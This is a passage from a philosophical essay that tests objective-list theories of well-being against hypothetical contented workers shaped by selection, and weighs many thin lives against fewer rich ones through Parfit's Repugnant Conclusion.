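If Cam came to want only to clean, he would have less friendship and knowledge. An objective-list theorist can count this as a loss because, on that view, both are good for him even if he no longer wants them. How much the contented workers are missing by this standard depends on what else is on the list.

### Which goods are on the list

Parfit suggested that the list might include being morally good, using one's reason, developing one's abilities, having children and raising them well, knowing things and appreciating what is truly beautiful. In an essay on education, White repeats these examples and Parfit's examples of bad things, such as being deceived, losing one's liberty or dignity, and taking pleasure in cruelty. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure,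 self-respect and virtue. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, suggests loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure.

An objective list doesn't explain why the things on it are good for us. Fletcher compares it to the Ten Commandments, which specify wrong acts, and contrasts these with the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them. A desire theory is like that theory because it explains why a thing is good for someone but leaves us to find out what she wants. On this way of sorting theories, hedonism is an objective list with one item, since hedonists hold that pleasure is good even for an ascetic who doesn't want it and tries to avoid it.

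Perfectionists do offer an explanation. They hold that a life goes well when it develops and uses the capacities central to the being's nature. In *Perfectionism* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Hurka argued that humans are essentially living bodies with theoretical and practical reason, so the best human life has physical vigour, knowledge and successful action. In his view, knowledge is worth more if it explains many other things one knows, and a goal is worth more if it extends over a long time or organises many smaller goals. Hurka presented this as an account of the good human life rather than of welfare, but others have used it as a theory of welfare.

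Nussbaum's list of central capabilities has ten entries: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She meant it as a minimum that every government owes its citizens. A capability is a real opportunity, so someone who fasts still has the capability to be well fed. But a real opportunity requires inner ability as well as outward circumstances, so giving the workers a month off and a football would not give them the capability for play if their minds could not respond to a game.

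### How the contented workers score

The table applies these lists to a worker who enjoys her task, whom nobody mistreats and who takes no interest in anyone else.

| List | Has | Has in part | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit | | Moral goodness, rational activity, developed abilities, knowledge | Parenthood, awareness of beauty |
| Fletcher | Happiness, pleasure | Achievement, self-respect, virtue | Friendship |
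| Rice | Pleasure | Achievement, autonomy, meaningful knowledge | Loving relationships |
| Nussbaum | Life, bodily health, bodily integrity (or their digital equivalents) | Senses, imagination and thought; practical reason; control over her environment | Emotional attachment, affiliation, other species, play |

Most of the doubtful cases are in the middle column. The worker spends all day succeeding at what she is trying to do, which sounds like achievement. But we usually expect an achievement to be difficult, and selection would tend to make the task easy for her. Her first thousand repetitions might also be an achievement in a way that the billionth isn't.

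Her knowledge raises a similar question. In *Rejecting Well-Being Invariabilism*, Fletcher (2009) imagines two people who have led identical lives of solitude and misery. Shortly before they die, one of them is left a note saying that gorillas can't swim. Fletcher finds it hard to believe that the note makes that person's life any better. A worker who has inspected a billion components knows a billion facts of about this importance. We could count only important truths, but Fletcher points out that we would then have to say what makes a truth important, other than that it benefits people. Hurka's test would help, since a worker who understands why her machine fails when it does has knowledge that explains many particular cases. But a repetitive job may offer little of this sort to learn.

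The worker also has few chances to exercise virtue. She is diligent, but she never has to resist the temptation to stop, and she can't be generous to people she doesn't care about. How well her goals meet Hurka's standard depends largely on what she thinks she is doing. If she only wants to finish this component and then the next one, her goals are tiny and unconnected. But if she sees every repetition as part of a project that will last ten thousand years, she may have a more extended goal than any human has ever had.

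The worker's life is poorest by the standard implicit in Bostrom's description of the activities that arguably give human life much of its meaning. He names fourteen, from humour and dancing to parenting and scientific discovery, and she does none of them. She also does badly on Parfit's list, where she has no good in full, although she suffers few of his evils unless someone deceives her about her work. She does better on Fletcher's list. He leaves open how to weigh his six goods, and mentions both the view that some amount of any one of them is enough for a good life and the view that some of them are necessary for one. On the first view the worker's life is good as well as happy, but on the second it is not good if friendship is one of the necessary goods.

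None of these lists includes variety. A person could have every good on Fletcher's list while doing much the same thing each day with the same few friends. If the workers' sameness is a defect, it may be one in their world more than in any single life, especially if most of them are copies of one another.

### Goods that leave their owner cold

If a contented worker cares nothing for friendship, Railton's argument that a person's good must be able to engage her seems to count against any list that includes friendship. Fletcher agrees that some lists would be intolerable. If the only goods were living in a certain community or doing a certain job, people who hated every minute could be doing well. But he thinks his own list avoids this, because each of its six goods partly consists of a favourable attitude. For example, nobody can have a friend without feeling affection for someone, or achieve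 anything without aiming at it.

This shows that nobody who has these goods finds them alien. The worker's case is different because she doesn't have friendship. Fletcher's list still implies that she would be better off if she came to love someone, though nothing in her present outlook makes that appealing. This violates Railton's principle if a good must appeal to her as she is now, but not if it need only appeal to her once she has it. Desire theorists will want the first reading, but it has an awkward consequence for ordinary people. A man who has never cared about children may adore his daughter from the day she is born, and it would be strange to say that her birth could do him no good until he began to take an interest.

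Hybrid theorists give engagement a larger role. Parfit considered the view that hedonists and list theorists are each half right. On this view, a person's good consists in having knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting these things. Either half has little or no value without the other.

A crude version of the view might score an activity by multiplying its worth, from 0 to 10, by the person's engagement in it, from 0 to 1. Suppose the worker's task has a worth of 1 and she is fully engaged in it, so she scores 1. A symphony has a worth of 8, but it doesn't engage her at all, so a concert scores 0 for her. A pianist who is almost completely absorbed in the same symphony scores 8 × 0.9 = 7.2. Making the worker leave her bench for the concert hall would therefore make her life worse, because her score would fall from 1 to 0.

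So hybrid theorists can call the workers' lives poor without claiming that anyone could improve them by force. Fletcher can say almost the same, since company that nobody wants isn't friendship. He also notes that even if something would be good for you, it doesn't follow that others may impose it on you. The only way to give the workers more would be to change what they care about. No list of goods settles whether anyone may do that without their consent, because that is a question about autonomy.

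The main problem for hybrid theories is that many simple pleasures seem good for us even though their objects are not especially worthy. A hot bath at the end of a cold day isn't a worthy object the way a symphony is, yet it would be odd to say that it does a tired person almost no good. A hybrid theorist could give some value to enjoyment alone. But then a worker who enjoys every minute of her day also gains a good deal, and her life no longer looks so poor.

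### When selection changes a being's nature

Perfectionists, who hold that it is good for a being to develop the capacities central to its nature, face a different difficulty. Selection has shaped a contented worker for one task, which she performs superbly, developing and using every capacity she has. A perfectionist who judges her by her own nature should therefore say that she flourishes more completely than most humans do. Her adaptation goes deeper than the fox's change of opinion about the grapes, because selection has also shaped the standard by which the perfectionist judges her life.

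One could reply that the workers are descended from humans and should meet the human standard. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan concludes that we distinguish a being's level of well-being from how well it fares by the standard for its kind. A dog has a much lower level of well-being than a typical human adult, but we don't normally think the dog is unfortunate, because it may have a good life for a dog.

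McMahan thinks it would be too crude to take that standard from the average member of the species. It would imply that hardly anyone was unfortunate in periods when nearly everyone's life was short and brutal, and that the workers stopped being unfortunate as soon as they became the majority. A better standard, which he thinks most people favour, compares a being's well-being with the levels open to those with the mental capacities typical of its species. This works well for the brutal periods, since people then had the same capacities as we do, but less well for selection. Once most members of the lineage have lost the capacity for attachment, that capacity is no longer typical, so the standard drops.

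Nussbaum's view at the time McMahan was writing has an even stranger result. She held that some properties are essential to being human because a life without them would be "too lacking, too impoverished, to be human at all". A contented worker might well lack these properties, but then she would not be human, and a list of human goods would not apply to her. A descendant could therefore fall short of the human standard if she were moderately deprived, but not if she were so deprived that the standard no longer applied to her.

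The alternative is to use one list for everybody. Lin (2018), in *Welfare Invariabilism*, defends the view that the same theory of welfare is true of every being that has a welfare. (Fletcher uses "invariabilism" for a different claim, that whatever benefits someone in one situation benefits people in all others.) Lin's view can seem wrong because flight seems to belong on a list for birds but not on one for people. The philosopher Richard Kraut wrote that unimpeded flying is good for birds, and that what is good for an animal depends on the kind of animal it is. A bird that can't fly is usually in serious trouble, whereas a person who can't fly isn't missing anything, as Barnes pointed out in defence of disabled people's testimony.

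The Rethink Priorities report *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* defends a single list of goods for different species. A bird flies to find food, escape predators and reach its mate. If flight is good for those reasons, it is only a means, and a theory of welfare is about what is good in itself. The report compares birds with fish, which get the same benefits by swimming, but the argument also applies to humans, who walk to get food. A bird and a person can have the same basic goods, such as pleasure and satisfied desires, even though they get them in different ways.

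For the contented workers, the question is whether lacking friendship is like lacking flight. If friendship is only a way for social animals to get security, help and enjoyment, then a worker who gets these in other ways lacks nothing by having no friends. Someone who thinks she does lack something must hold that friendship is good in itself, even for a mind that selection never equipped for it. A single list can apply to all beings even if some of them can't have every good on it. Fish probably can't engage in theoretical contemplation, but it could still be a good that they miss out on.

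Another of Lin's arguments supports the single list. In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, Lin criticises theories that are true of adults but not of newborn babies. If a simpler theory is true of babies, a child who is doing extremely well could drop to a neutral or negative level merely by gaining a new capacity, which isn't plausible. Lists relative to kind can have the same result. If an engineer gave a flourishing worker a capacity for friendship while she slept, she could go back to work in the morning as happily as before, yet be seriously deprived on a list relative to her new kind. An owner could also "cure" a lonely upload by removing her capacity for company. On a single list, neither change makes any difference by itself, since the worker has no friends before or after the operation and the upload is still alone.

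Using a single list seems to make us pity the workers as McTaggart pitied his cat. McMahan's distinction can avoid most of this problem. The workers may have a low level of well-being without being unfortunate, just as a healthy dog does. We then have no reason to feel sorry for any worker, or to think she has received less than she was due. But when we choose between futures, we partly choose which kinds of being will exist, and for that choice their level of well-being seems more relevant than how well each does for its kind. Otherwise a planet of perfectly healthy dogs could be a better outcome than a planet of people who fell slightly short of human flourishing.

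The single true list of goods may also differ from the one humans have written down. The workers might have goods we barely know, such as total absorption in a task that lasts for centuries rather than the hour or two humans manage. A list theorist therefore has to allow that she may be undercounting the goods in their lives.

### Many thin lives against fewer rich ones

Even if each worker's life scores low on the list, a future with enough workers could have the higher total score. The two invented futures contained 1 million people with varied lives and 10 million contented workers. Suppose each varied life scores 6, with a full point for each of Parfit's six goods, and each worker's life scores 0.5 for her small share of four of them. The varied future then totals 6 million and the workers' future 5 million. With more than 12 million workers, the workers' future would have the higher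 total.

The result is just as sensitive to the scores. With 10 million workers, the varied future has the higher total only if each worker scores less than 0.6. On Fletcher's list, a joyful worker might get full marks for both happiness and pleasure. She would then score at least 2, bringing the workers' total to at least 20 million. So replacing the desire theory with an objective list doesn't settle the matter in favour of the varied future, at least if we add up the scores.

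Such addition leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and Parfit's *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* gives the best-known picture of it. He imagines an enormous population, Z, whose lives are barely worth living. Nothing bad happens to these people, but the only good things they have are "muzak and potatoes" (Muzak is the bland recorded music played in shops and lifts).

The people in Z have little happiness, whereas the contented workers may be delighted with their lives. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius (2022) describes the good things in lives like those in Z as uniformly poor in quality. That description fits the workers better than "little happiness" does, provided their joy doesn't itself count as a high-quality good.

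Parfit suggested that we could resist the conclusion by giving special importance to the best things in life. A change that destroys one of them would then be for the worse, even if it brings the people affected a much larger total benefit. He called this view Perfectionism, though it concerns things like the best music, love and understanding rather than the fulfilment of a being's nature. If it is right, no number of contented workers could make up for a world in which nobody loved anyone or listened to Mozart.

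The main objection, which Parfit himself raised, is that there is no gap in quality between the best things and the rest. Mozart is far better than muzak, but Haydn is only slightly worse than Mozart, other composers are only slightly worse than Haydn, and so on down to muzak. It is hard to believe that at some point a tiny loss of quality outweighs any gain in quantity, however large.

Selection might well proceed in such steps. If, starting from the varied future, the average list score falls by 10% each generation while the population grows by 20%, the total rises by 8% per generation. After 24 generations, almost 80 million people have lives that score just under 0.5, about the same as the workers' lives, and the total has grown from 6 million to about 38 million. If the end is worse than the beginning, it seems that at least one generation must have been worse than the one before it,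 though nobody could say which.

In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) later avoided that last inference by arguing that comparisons between very different goods are often imprecise, so that one thing can be neither better nor worse than another without being exactly as good. If so, the twenty-fourth generation could be worse than the first even if no generation was worse than the one before it. This couldn't happen if each generation were at least as good as the one before. Imprecision makes Parfit's suggestion easier to defend, but it also means that people living through the decline might never be able to show that things had got worse.

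His suggestion would also protect less than it seems to, because a world keeps the best things in life as long as somebody has them. If a worker uses a tenth of the resources of a person with a varied life, the resources for a million people with varied lives could instead support 100,000 of them and 9 million workers, without losing anything of the highest quality. Someone who finds that future bleak must care about how many people have the best things, as well as whether those things survive.

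Others would accept the sum. *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* argues that some instances of Parfit's conclusion don't seem repugnant, so large numbers of modest lives can't be what is wrong with the ones that do. A list theorist who agreed could say that a future with 20 million workers is better than one with a million people living varied lives, and still think that each worker has much less than each of those people.

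### Defending a list to those who don't share it

The workers would see no reason to accept any of these lists. Fletcher suggests testing whether something is good for people by imagining two lives that are identical except that one also includes it. If we think a person is better off with friendship, for example, we have some evidence that friendship belongs on the list. A contented worker applying this test would probably judge the two lives equal, or prefer the one with more time for work. She might write her own list, with precision and output at the top, and human beings would do terribly by it.

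Fletcher answers the charge that an objective list is arbitrary by arguing that every explanation stops somewhere. A hedonist can't say why pleasure is good for us, and a desire theorist can't say why getting what we want is good for us. This is a fair defence against rival philosophers, who are in the same position, but it gives the worker no reason to prefer our stopping point to hers.

The worker's disagreement doesn't prove us wrong either, because people can be mistaken about what benefits them. Kelley, in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, describes Felicity, a philosophy professor who becomes convinced that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She has a happy marriage, loving children, a distinguished career and great skill at the piano, and dies peacefully at 85. These things were plainly good for her despite her belief, so a person's theory of welfare doesn't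 determine her welfare. But Felicity enjoyed and wanted most of them, whereas the worker differs from us in what she loves as well as in her theory.

A list theorist can point out that her list includes, or could include, skill, achievement and enjoyment of one's work, which the worker values, while the worker's list leaves out most of what humans value. The list theorist therefore needn't treat the worker's whole life as a mistake, though this doesn't prove that the longer list is right.

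A civilisation that can design minds may have to act on a theory of welfare before anyone has settled which theory is correct. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's "Better Futures" series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) discuss what happens if it acts on the wrong one. They note that hedonism, desire theories and objective lists mostly have similar practical implications today, because money, health and education benefit people on all three. The implications would diverge once people could create very different kinds of minds. A future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth, could lose almost everything of value if an objective-list theory is true. If only conscious experience matters, a future of rich human lives could be a tremendous waste of resources that might have supported happiness machines.

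Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mistake like this could persist in a world that everyone in it approved of. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, and argue that even this could fall far short of what was possible because of a single flaw that nobody noticed. In one of their examples, a future made up almost entirely of identical lives, each designed to be as good as possible, might lose most of its value if diversity matters. The same could be true of a world of copied workers, even if each worker's life went well.

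How much we would lose by choosing the wrong one of the two invented futures depends on how we add up value. The worker future scores 20 million and the varied future 4 million if we count satisfied minus frustrated preferences, so wrongly choosing the varied future would yield a fifth of the available value. Wrongly choosing the worker future would still yield 5 million out of 6 million by the list scores. On those figures, the worker future would be the safer choice. But if Parfit was right that quantity can't make up for losing the best things in life, choosing it could be by far the worse mistake.
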